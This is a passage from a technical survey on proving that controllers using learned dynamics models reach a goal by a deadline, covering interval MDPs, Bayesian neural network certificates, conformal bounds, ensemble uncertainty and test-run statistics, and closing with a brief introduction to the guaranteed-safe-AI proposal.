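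- *Reachset conformance*: at each step, the model's reachable set contains every output the real system could produce.
- *Trace conformance*: the model can reproduce every whole sequence of outputs.
- *Simulation conformance*: the model can reproduce every sequence of states and outputs together.

Reachset conformance is enough to prove that the system is in the goal at one particular step, because if the model's reachable set at that step lies inside G, so does the real system's. It isn't enough to prove the general arrival property, in which different runs may arrive at different steps.

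The cruder controller that always applies −1 shows that a real system can stay inside the model's set at every step and still miss the goal. Every run of its model from [4, 5] passes through G by step 5, but a real system could follow the run 4.9, 3.9, 2.9, 1.9, 0.9, −0.9, which jumps over G. Trace conformance rules this out because the model has no run that moves from 0.9 to −0.9. A verifier that removes runs as they reach G, or combines different arrival steps, should therefore use a trace-conformant model.

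These definitions cover everything the real system can do, but the linear program uses only recorded behavior. If the largest error in the recordings is 0.08, the one-dimensional example meets a deadline of 5, but a later error of 0.15 would invalidate the proof. Lützow and colleagues bound the probability that the model fails to account for a new recording, provided that recording comes from the same distribution as the old ones. This condition can fail if the planner steers the system into states that the old recordings don't cover.

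*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that connecting reachset-conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole, and demonstrates this on a car's brake system. Engineers can therefore model a component from its own measurements and enlarge the model's uncertainty if a supplier changes the component.

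### Models learned from images

When a robot acts on camera images, perception adds another error to bound. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) assume that the dynamics are known up to bounded noise, and learn a function that compresses each image into a few numbers related to the state. They treat the difference between these numbers and their expected values as a disturbance, with an empirical bound that depends on where the robot is. The controller can then move to places where the images are more informative. The guarantee covers constraints along the way, and the same formulation allows constraints on the final state, which could express reaching the goal.

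*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the state is known. An encoder turns recent images into a *latent state*, a vector with no predefined physical meaning, and a network predicts how it changes. The method uses held-out data to calibrate a bound on the prediction errors, then computes tubes that contain the latent state with a chosen probability. It also requires the tubes to stay in a trusted domain, a region that resembles the data.

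The goal is an image, and the planner minimizes the distance between the image's latent vector and the current one. The theorem guarantees containment in the tubes but not arrival at the goal. In a task with two robot arms and a rope, the method avoided the obstacle in all 35 runs but reached the goal in only 31. Without any constraints, the planner always reached the goal but was safe only 54% of the time. When pushing a T-shaped block, even the unconstrained planner succeeded only 52% of the time. Nath and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the distance measure, because two latent vectors can be close even when the maneuver between them is long.

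A proof of arrival would also need a set of latent vectors that correspond only to physical states inside G. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) counts the goal as reached when the latent distance falls below a threshold, and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee success on the real system. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) estimates how long its controller takes to reach each target by running the controller inside the learned model. A proof would have to bound these times, but the estimates include errors from both the model and the test for arrival.

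Recognition error narrows the range of readings that guarantee the system has reached its goal. Suppose the planner in the one-dimensional example sees only a camera reading that is always within 0.2 of the true position, and the model predicts the next reading to within 0.1. Starting positions in [4, 5] can give readings up to 5.2, and only readings within 0.3 of zero guarantee that the system is in G. The worst run of readings is 5.2, 4.3, 3.4, 2.5, 1.6, 0.7, 0.1, so the provable deadline rises from 5 to 6 steps. Establishing the 0.2 bound requires measurements of the true position, even if the planner never uses them.

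## Computing the probability of arrival under a Bayesian model

A worst-case error bound has to cover the largest possible error, however rare. If one step in ten thousand can go badly wrong, there may be no provable deadline even though nearly every run arrives on time. If the model gives a probability distribution over next states, a verifier can compute the probability of arrival instead. In a Bayesian model, this distribution covers both randomness in the system and *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data.

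### The recursion

Let Pk(x) be the probability that a run from x enters G within k steps and touches no forbidden state before that. P0 is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. The later functions follow from this rule:

**P(k+1)(x) = 1 in G, 0 in forbidden states, and the expected value of Pk at the next state everywhere else.**

The calculation for the probability of arrival works backward, as it does for must-reach sets, but uses probabilities instead of yes or no. The result is exact for the model, whereas supermartingales only give a bound. However, the method requires a value for every state and every number of remaining steps.

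Suppose a system is five moves from its goal and has six steps left. At each step it attempts one move, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the system where it is. If the first attempt succeeds, four moves and five steps remain, and the probability of arrival is 0.919. If it fails, five moves and five steps remain, and the probability of arrival is 0.590. The probability of arrival by step 6 is therefore 0.9 × 0.919 + 0.1 × 0.590 = 0.886.

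If the success rate could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, the same recursion gives a range:

| Deadline | Success rate 0.9 | Lowest, rate in [0.85, 0.95] | Highest, rate in [0.85, 0.95] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.444 | 0.774 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.776 | 0.967 |
| 7 | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.996 |

If at least 90% of runs must arrive, the controller meets a deadline of 7 and misses a deadline of 5, whatever the true rate is. Whether it meets a deadline of 6 depends on the true rate.

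### Cells with interval probabilities

A system with continuous states has infinitely many values to compute, so the verifier divides the state space into cells and stores one lower bound per cell. The probability of moving to another cell depends on the system's position within its current cell, so the verifier uses an interval that contains the probability for every position. The result is an *interval Markov decision process* (interval MDP), a model with finitely many states and actions in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit.

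For example, let the disturbance in the one-dimensional system be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. From x = 1.2 the planner aims for 0.2, and the next state is in G = [−0.5, 0.5] with probability 0.93. From x = 1.4 it aims for 0.4, and the probability is 0.69. The probability for any state in the cell [1.2, 1.4] therefore lies in [0.69, 0.93]. Cutting the cell in half gives narrower intervals, [0.84, 0.93] for [1.2, 1.3] and [0.69, 0.84] for [1.3, 1.4].

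To find a cell's lower bound, the verifier looks for the worst distribution that the intervals allow. Suppose a cell can lead to three others:

| Next cell | Probability of arrival from there | Transition interval | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.6 |
| Near the goal | 0.8 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.2 |
| Forbidden | 0 | [0, 0.2] | 0.2 |

The verifier first gives each destination its lower limit, which uses 0.7 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.3 to the worst destinations first, up to their upper limits. The bound is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76.

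The bounds stay sound from step to step because, if the stored value for k steps doesn't exceed the true probability anywhere in any cell, its worst-case expectation can't exceed the true probability for k + 1 steps. Under the rules in *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), a cell counts as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal, and the cells counted as forbidden must cover the whole forbidden region. Standard tools can do the calculation, including PRISM and Storm, which are named in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026).

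### Bayesian neural networks

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over all its weights instead of a single value for each one. This distribution, called the *posterior*, describes how plausible each set of weights is given the data. The network's predictions for the next state are more spread out where plausible sets of weights give different predictions.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability of arrival when such a network is the dynamics model. They work backward from the deadline. For each cell and each number of remaining steps, the method does the following:

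1. It chooses a target value v, based on the bounds already computed for nearby cells.
2. It samples a set of weights from the posterior and widens each weight into a small interval.
3. It uses interval arithmetic to propagate the whole cell, every action the controller could take there, and all these weights through the network. It then widens the result to allow for noise.
4. It accepts the box of weights if every cell the result touches has a bound of at least v.
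5. After many samples, it sets the cell's new bound to v × η^n × (the posterior probability of all the accepted weights).

Here n is the number of state variables, and η is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within the range allowed in step 3. The experiments used η = 0.99. With four state variables, η^n is 0.96, so each step lowers the bound by at least 4%, and the bound for a state ten steps from the goal is at most 0.67. A larger η would reduce this loss but widen the boxes.

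The policies in the 2021 experiments were neural networks trained with a planner that samples thousands of random action sequences. The certificates apply to these networks, not to the planner. In three navigation tasks, the average certified probabilities were 0.44, 0.79 and 0.67, while simulated success rates were 0.74, 1.00 and 1.00. The simulations also used the Bayesian network, so this comparison shows how loose the bounds are, but not whether the model is accurate.

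The same calculation can improve a policy. At each cell and step, the method tries many actions and keeps the one with the highest bound. This kind of optimization raised the certified probabilities in the three tasks to 0.96, 0.86 and 0.97. The hovercraft average of 0.97 is higher than η = 0.99 allows for any state outside the goal. The average may include states already in the goal, or the test may have used another setting.

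Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the method on a point mass with four state variables, which had to pass obstacles and reach a goal within 50 steps:

| Obstacles | Policy | Simulated success | Average certified probability | Share of states with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
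| One | Optimized for the bound | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Three | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| Three | Optimized for the bound | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | Optimized for the bound | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

Optimizing policies for the bound greatly increased its average over states and also improved simulated success. But the guarantee for a start set is the lowest bound of any cell in the set, not the average, and even the optimized policies had states with a bound of zero.

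Certification took about 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores, and optimizing the policy took 8 hours. The policies for the first two layouts used a grid of 30,625 cells. A grid over twelve variables, with only five divisions of each, would have 244 million cells, and certification at the same rate would take more than five years. The papers also report results for a car with more than 20 state variables and a point-mass problem scaled up to 48 dimensions, but only for one step, not for arrival by a later deadline.

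Deeper networks also weaken the bounds. The average certified probability fell from 0.811 with one layer to 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Taking more samples of the weights raised the three-layer average to 0.867 and made the calculation take 1.5 times as long, so much of the loss came from conservative bounds that more computation could tighten.

### The posterior can be wrong

The bound holds for one particular posterior, and computers can only approximate the posterior of a neural network. Wicker and colleagues compared two approximations on the layout with one obstacle. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* represents the posterior with a collection of sampled networks. *Variational inference* fits a simpler distribution, which takes less computation but tends to understate uncertainty.

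For the learned policies, the average certified probability was 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.399 with variational inference. The simulated success rates were much closer, at 0.789 and 0.832. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound with variational inference to its uncertainty, which was 5 to 10 times smaller. An overconfident model can therefore have a higher certified probability even though it is less likely to describe the real system correctly. After optimization for the bound, the average certified probabilities were almost equal, at 0.789 and 0.762.

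### One fixed law, or a new one at every step

Even with a perfect posterior, the recursion would have another problem. It averages over the posterior at every step, which is equivalent to drawing new weights each time the system moves. Wicker and colleagues state this and note that it is common in the literature. But a real system usually has one fixed law, so if the model is wrong about friction at step 1, the same error recurs at step 2.

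The five-move chain shows how much this can matter. Suppose the data leave two possibilities. With probability 0.9 every move works, and with probability 0.1 no move ever works. The average success rate is 0.9, so the recursion gives the same answers as before:

| Deadline | New law drawn at every step | One fixed law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.974 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

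Redrawing understates the probability of arrival for short deadlines and overstates it for long ones. By step 10, it gives a probability of failure of about 1 in 7,000, but the correct value is 1 in 10. Even the correct probability of arrival, 0.9, is a degree of belief, not a success rate, because either every run of the actual system arrives or none does.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, found the same problem in predictions from Gaussian processes. In one example, x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ + w(k), where θ is an unknown offset with standard deviation σ. If θ stays constant, it eventually contributes a standard deviation of 20σ to the state. If it is redrawn at every step, the draws partly cancel and contribute only 3.2σ. They avoid the problem by making each new draw consistent with the earlier ones, or by drawing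 a whole function at the start of each simulated run. Both techniques improve the simulations but do not provide proofs.

In a certificate for one fixed law, the same weights would have to work at every step. Suppose that, at each of 20 steps, weights drawn from the posterior work with probability 0.95. Redrawing the weights at every step gives a probability of 0.36 that all 20 steps work. With fixed weights, that probability could be anything from 0 to 0.95, depending on how far the 20 sets of working weights overlap, so 0.36 is not a sound lower bound for a system whose law is fixed.

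Interval models avoid this problem if the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, which still has to be shown. Their lower bound holds for every sequence of allowed distributions, including those in which the distribution never changes, so the chain's bound of 0.926 holds for any fixed success rate between 0.85 and 0.95.

### Intervals from Gaussian processes

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, build an interval MDP from noisy measurements of an unknown system. They compute each cell's image under the Gaussian process's mean prediction. If the image lies inside another cell with a margin of ε, the lower limit for that transition is the probability that the regression error is at most ε. If the image only partly overlaps the other cell, the limits are 0 and 1, which don't constrain the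 transition probability. The verifier then sorts the starting cells into those that meet the requirement, those that don't, and those it can't decide.

The method could suit planners that are too complicated to analyze. Jackson and colleagues point out that the unknown function may include a black-box controller, in which case the Gaussian process learns the closed loop directly. But the closed loop must then be smooth, and a planner that switches abruptly between plans would violate this assumption.

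The system in the paper moves deterministically once the controller has chosen an action, so the true transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. The model's intermediate values come from uncertainty about the regression. If the controller acts on the exact state and does not randomize, every run from a given state has the same outcome, so a bound of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of runs from that state will arrive.

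The error bound also requires a limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of how large and how rough the function is relative to the kernel. Jackson and colleagues derive this limit from the function's largest value, but their formula is wrong in general because a function can be small and still vary rapidly. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) on [−0.5, 0.5], the function x·exp(−x²/2) has norm 1, but the formula gives an upper limit of 0.57. A certificate that uses the formula may therefore rest on an error band that is too narrow, so engineers need to justify the limit another way.

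*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) also assumes a known bound on this norm, but treats the unknown part of the dynamics as one fixed function throughout the run. It aims to compute a reachable set that contains the true trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. If that set lies inside G at some step up to T, the system reaches G by the deadline with at least the same probability.

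### Intervals from counting

A verifier can also estimate transition probabilities by counting, without fitting a model. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) starts with recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. An assumed Lipschitz bound on the dynamics limits how much the next state could have differed if the system had started elsewhere in the same cell under the same noise, so each recorded next state becomes a box of possible next states. The number of boxes entirely inside a destination cell gives the lower limit on the transition probability, and the number that touch the cell gives the upper limit.

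Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals then account for the limited number of samples. If all N boxes from a cell lie inside the same destination, the lower limit on the probability of moving there is b^(1/N), where b is the allowed chance that this one limit is wrong. With b equal to one in a million, 100 samples give 0.871 and 1,000 give 0.986. Over seven such steps, the certified probability of arrival is 0.38 with 100 samples per cell and 0.91 with 1,000. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports the same effect in experiments: fewer samples widened the intervals significantly and lowered the certified probabilities. It also reports that Clopper-Pearson intervals were tighter than those from an older technique, the scenario approach.

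The value of b must be tiny because all the limits must be correct at once. Nazeri and colleagues reduce the number of limits by handling each state variable separately. With κ divisions per variable and n variables, an ordinary interval MDP stores 2κ^(2n) numbers per action, while theirs stores 2nκ^(n+1). For four variables with 20 divisions each, their model stores 2,000 times fewer numbers. On test systems with up to four state variables, their method certified probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than a leading earlier method did, and used up to 23 times less memory.

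This approach separates uncertainty due to the recorded data from uncertainty about the runs. With confidence 1 − β over the recorded data, all the intervals are correct, and when they are, the certified probability applies to the runs. The guarantee covers all policies for the interval model, so engineers can use the same data to choose a policy and to certify it. But these policies apply one action throughout each cell. To certify a planner whose action varies within a cell, the verifier would also have to enlarge the boxes to cover that variation.

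The guarantee assumes that the noise is independent across variables. It also needs a Lipschitz bound that does not come from the data, as ForeReach does for worst-case errors.

### Checking the model checker

The programs that compute these probabilities can be wrong. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four causes: programming errors, unsound algorithms, rounding, and errors in outside software. They have the program output a certificate that a much simpler program can check, and they proved the simpler program correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

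The certificates are for ordinary Markov decision processes, in which every transition probability is known exactly. To certify a lower bound, the program gives each state s a claimed probability x(s). The checker confirms that outside the goal, x(s) is at most the expected value of x at the next state, whichever action the controller takes.

That check alone would accept a claimed probability of 1 for the agent that waits forever, because waiting leads back to a state with the same claim. The certificate therefore also gives each state a number r(s), which must be 0 in the goal. For every action in any other state, r(s) must be at least 1 more than the smallest r among the possible next states. It must also be finite wherever the claimed probability is positive. No finite r(s) meets these conditions for a state outside the goal that leads only to itself.

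These certificates concern eventual arrival. To cover a deadline, engineers can include the number of remaining steps in the state, so that a run fails if the count reaches zero before it arrives. In the five-move chain, the claimed probabilities would then include 0.590 with five moves and five steps left, and 0.885 with five moves and six steps left.

Rounding can make a certificate invalid even when every claim in it is true. Suppose the program rounds the chain's probabilities down to two decimals and claims 0.88 for five moves in six steps, 0.91 for four moves in five steps, and 0.59 for five moves in five steps. All three are correct lower bounds. But from the last two the checker computes 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.878, which is less than 0.88, so it rejects the certificate.

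Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 problems. A standard algorithm with floating-point arithmetic produced 171 valid certificates and 225 invalid ones. Rounding in the safe direction and taking smaller steps raised the number of valid certificates to 338. An algorithm with exact fractions produced 351 valid certificates and no invalid ones, but didn't finish on the other 96 problems. Together, the last two methods certified 396 problems. The checks also exposed programming errors in Storm during development.

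Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually ran out of time above 10 million. A point-mass grid of 30,625 cells with a 50-step deadline would have about 1.6 million states once each state includes the step count, so producing a certificate for it may be feasible. But it would be an interval model, which the verified checker does not yet accept. Extending the checker should be possible, since it would only have to find the worst distribution for each cell, as in the three-cell example.

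The verification by Chatterjee and colleagues begins after Storm has built the model, so it does not cover the software that constructs the Markov decision process or reads it from a file. The checker also cannot detect an overconfident posterior or a wrong Lipschitz bound, because it receives only the resulting transition probabilities.

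## What model uncertainty, conformal bounds and test runs show by comparison

A certificate covers every allowed run, but only after someone has analyzed the planner and justified a bound on the model's error. Engineers often rely on evidence that takes less work, such as the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, a bound calculated from past prediction errors, or a series of test runs. Each supports a different claim about timely arrival:

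| Evidence | What the claim covers | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Every run from every state in X0, under every allowed disturbance | The error bound ε holds, and the verified planner is the one that runs | The real error exceeds ε, or the method can't prove a true property |
| Ensemble spread | One prediction or plan, with no stated probability | Models disagree where they are wrong | All the models make the same mistake |
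| Conformal bound | A new task from the same distribution as the calibration tasks | The new task is interchangeable with the old ones | The planner or its surroundings change after calibration |
| Test runs | The success rate over a distribution of tasks | The test tasks are independent draws from the tasks met in use | The tests miss rare or new conditions |

### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

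An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting weights and different samples or orderings of the data. To estimate uncertainty, the planner gives every model the same state and action and measures how much their predictions differ. For example, if three models predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4, the standard deviation is 0.22. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, because there is little data there to constrain them.

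The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two opposite uses of model uncertainty. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward so that the agent avoids regions where uncertainty is high, while Plan2Explore rewards disagreement between models so that the agent collects data in those regions. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) describes a third use in MOReL, which ends an imagined run with a penalty once it enters a region where the models disagree too much.

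These uses fail when the models share an error. Suppose three models of the one-dimensional system all learn from data without disturbances. Each predicts x + u, so they agree perfectly, even after a steady push of +0.6 begins. With that push, a run from 5 goes to 4.6, 4.2 and so on down to 0.6, where it stays forever, just outside the goal.

Khan and Šiljak found a similar failure in DINO-WM, a world model that plans from camera images. They trained three predictors on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, changed the simulator partway through each of 200 runs, and compared each run with an identical one without the change. A slippery floor multiplied the error in the predicted block position by 2.79, but disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times that level. An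 alarm that went off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

The cause was that the predictors did not use the block's motion between images. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the past images with copies of the current one, prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. The training data had contained only one level of friction, and the block had moved only while the robot pushed it, so using its motion would have helped little during training. Adding more varied models wouldn't help if none of them used this information. The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, but the released model didn't use the motion either.

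Under normal conditions, disagreement predicted one-step errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. At 15 steps ahead the correlation was only 0.22, which is a problem for a planner that compares long predictions. *Biased Dreams* (2026) also reports that in world models with recurrent memory, imagined runs drift towards familiar states, where the models agree, even when the real system would go elsewhere.

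Disagreement can also rank errors well but greatly underestimate their size. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a released ensemble of five models that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a calibrated normal distribution.

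This is partly because the five models share 89% of their parameters. The released code also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, so their differences don't accumulate as the error does. Letting each model continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. Singh also rescaled the disagreement separately for each prediction length, which brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. But only 84% of errors were then within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. The rescaled spread still understates the largest errors, which a proof of arrival depends on.

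### Why planners find the model's mistakes

A planner tends to choose plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose 300 plans have the same true cost, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will then be about 2.9 below the true cost, on average. Searching longer can increase this error.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect by executing the current plan after every round of the search. On a task that required moving between two rooms through a door, the success rate of the cross-entropy method peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had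 solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

On the door task, neither the model's predicted cost nor the distance from its predicted final state to the training data separated failing plans from successful ones better than chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the loss from 52% to 37%, but the model still mispredicted some sequences of ordinary actions.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the model on corrected versions of the trajectories the planner produces. Tian and colleagues keep the model unchanged and modify the planner's objective. They train a small network to infer, from two consecutive predicted states, the sum of the five actions between them. The planner then penalizes any plan whose actions don't add up to the inferred sum. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%, but it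 doesn't bound the remaining errors. They reached 82% by instead correcting faulty position labels in the training data and retraining.

Penalizing uncertainty can make a planner less safe. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) penalized a simulated robot's plans according to how much an ensemble of models disagreed about them. The robot moved among obstacles it could only partly observe, and its collision rate rose from 26% without the penalty to 34% with the largest one. Disagreement had a correlation of less than 0.15 with closeness to a collision, so the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, including narrow corridors near moving obstacles. A penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut the collision rate to 1%, and one based on a network trained on past collisions cut it to 14%.

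Wang limits the claim to partly observable settings with abrupt costs, and says that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results when the robot can observe everything and the dynamics are smooth. Wang also warns that too large a penalty of any kind can keep the robot from reaching its goal. A planner that avoids uncertainty by waiting past the deadline has failed its task.

### Deriving a conformal bound

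*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a bound with a stated probability, whatever the model. For a planner, it can work as follows:

1. Run N calibration tasks on the real system. For each one, record a score R, the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any step.
2. Choose an allowed failure probability α, and let k be (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Let q be the kth smallest score, and use it as the bound for the next task.

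If the new task is interchangeable with the old ones, an assumption called *exchangeability*, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that the new score is among the k smallest is therefore k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. For α = 0.05, the smallest usable N is 19, and q is then the largest of the 19 scores.

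The 95% is an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) contrasts this with a guarantee for the set they have. With 19 calibration tasks, there is a 13.5% chance that q covers less than 90% of new tasks. With 59, the largest score covers at least 95% of new tasks with 95% confidence.

A bound on each step separately is much weaker than a bound on the whole run. If the error at each step is within its bound with probability 99%, the chance of at least one violation can be as high as 1% times the number of steps. The guarantee for the whole run is therefore only 95% over 5 steps, 50% over 50 steps, and nothing over 100. Guaranteeing 95% over 50 steps this way requires 99.9% at each step, and therefore at least 999 calibration runs. The score above requires only 19 runs because it takes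 the largest error in each run.

The whole-run bound isn't always tighter in practice. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compared whole-run and per-step bounds using 1,000 calibration runs. The two gave nearly the same result in most tests, and the per-step bounds did better for one drone.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, turn the bound q into a guarantee of arrival by shrinking the goal and enlarging the obstacles by q. If the predicted run solves this harder task and the real run stays within q of the prediction, the real run solves the original task. They tested this on a simulated drone with a learned model and random disturbances, using 100 calibration tasks. With a target of 90%, every plan the planner returned succeeded,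 compared with about 55% when the planner treated the model as exact.

The guarantee applies to a randomly drawn task, so a planner could meet a 90% guarantee by always succeeding on the easiest 90% of tasks and always failing on the rest. The guarantee is also weaker for the plans a planner returns than it appears from the results. If the planner finds a plan for only half the tasks, all the failures could be in that half, and a 90% guarantee would allow 20% of the returned plans to fail.

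### When the planner changes the distribution

Exchangeability is hard to maintain because the planner chooses which predictions to rely on. Engineers might calibrate the model on ordinary plans, then let an optimizer search for the plan with the best predicted score. Tian and colleagues' results show that the model's error on that plan can be much larger than on the calibration plans.

Natraj and colleagues avoid this in their theorem by defining each task's score as the largest error over every action sequence that solves the task according to the model. The bound then holds whichever plan the planner picks. But nobody can execute every sequence, so they used ten per task in their experiments. The guarantee doesn't cover a planner that finds another sequence with a larger error.

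The plan can also change how others behave. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulate a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. Changing the car's plan changes the pedestrian's path, so the old calibration data no longer apply. With ordinary conformal bounds calibrated once, the share of pedestrian paths inside the predicted region fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%.

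Their robust version recalibrates after each round of 1,000 runs, then enlarges the bound to allow for the next change of plan:

**new radius = q + β × (largest change in any action),**

where β limits how far a change in the car's actions can move the pedestrian. The plan depends on the radius and the radius depends on the plan, so the method looks for a radius large enough for the plan it produces. In a test with drones, the initial radius was 8 meters and the recorded paths required only 1.31. A product of two sensitivities, κ = 0.6, described how strongly plans and paths affected each other. The next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 meters, and it shrank to about 1 meter over later rounds.

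Coverage stayed at or above the target in both tests. The method needs a safe initial radius and reliable sensitivity limits. If engineers estimate those limits from data, the guarantee depends on the estimates.

Other robust methods directly assume a limit on the difference between the calibration and deployment distributions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) measures this difference with a statistical distance. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most 0.04, a 95% bound still covers at least 91% of new tasks, but someone has to justify the 0.04 limit.

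### What test runs can establish

Test runs require no model and no analysis of the planner. They include the effects of replanning, random search, late actions and sensor errors, which a certificate must represent correctly.

Suppose the true success rate is p. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. If p were below 0.95, 59 straight successes would have a probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 successes without a failure give 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. The same level of confidence in a higher rate takes many more runs:

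| Success rate to establish | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Establishing a 95% success rate takes 59 runs if no failures are allowed, or 93 if one is. Engineers have to choose the number of runs and allowed failures in advance, because a team that keeps testing until it gets 59 successes in a row will eventually get them even with a poor planner.

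A milder version of this problem affects Smith and colleagues' method, which tests a new batch of starting states each time it shrinks its certified ball. If it tries up to ten batches, the chance of wrongly accepting a ball could be ten times as large as for one batch. The batches are also larger than necessary. Each contains 158 states, but 66 successes would show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10%.

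These figures apply only to the distribution of tasks in the tests, so 299 successful runs on a dry floor are not evidence about a wet one. If a planner always fails from 1% of the start set, 59 randomly chosen starts will all fall outside that 1% in 55% of cases. A certificate for the whole start set covers that 1% too.

### Calibrated errors in a reachable-set proof

Engineers can combine measured errors with a proof. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes conformal prediction as a calibration layer on top of reachable sets computed from data or with a learned model.

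In the one-dimensional example, let each score be the largest one-step model error during a run with the planner in control. Suppose 19 such runs give q = 0.1. With probability at least 95%, every error in the next run is at most 0.1, and the reachable sets prove that a run with errors this small arrives by step 5. If q were 0.25, the proven deadline would be step 6. The proof covers every pattern of errors up to q, so the data are needed only to bound the probability that the errors stay within q. The calibration runs must use the same planner and the same distribution of starts as the next run.

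Ma and colleagues verify safety with a related combination. They place a conformal region around each predicted state, then check whether these regions avoid the unsafe set from 2,000 more random starts. To verify arrival, they would instead check whether one of the regions up to step T lies inside G. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, their formula guarantees a probability of only 83%, because it allows 10% for errors outside the regions and smaller amounts for the limited number of starts.

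Their theorem also assumes 90% coverage from every individual start, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average across starts. Adding the failure probabilities instead of multiplying the success probabilities avoids that assumption and still gives 82%.

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) vary the bound with the planned state and action, giving more weight to calibration errors measured nearby. Each bound is an ellipsoid of possible errors. The planner then chooses a trajectory and a feedback rule together, and computes a tube of reachable states that allows for these errors. Where the data are sparse, the tube widens and the robot keeps further from obstacles.

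The theorem subtracts a term for the difference between the calibration errors and the errors along the plan. This term depends on unknown distributions, so the data alone can't show how large it is. The failure probabilities also add up over every step and new plan. With a failure probability of 0.1% per step, 10 steps per plan and 20 rounds of planning, the total can reach 20%.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

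Similar questions arise in a dispute over how to make powerful AI systems safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an approach with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for systems whose failures could be catastrophic. They don't claim the guarantee is absolute. It may instead be a bound on the probability of harm.

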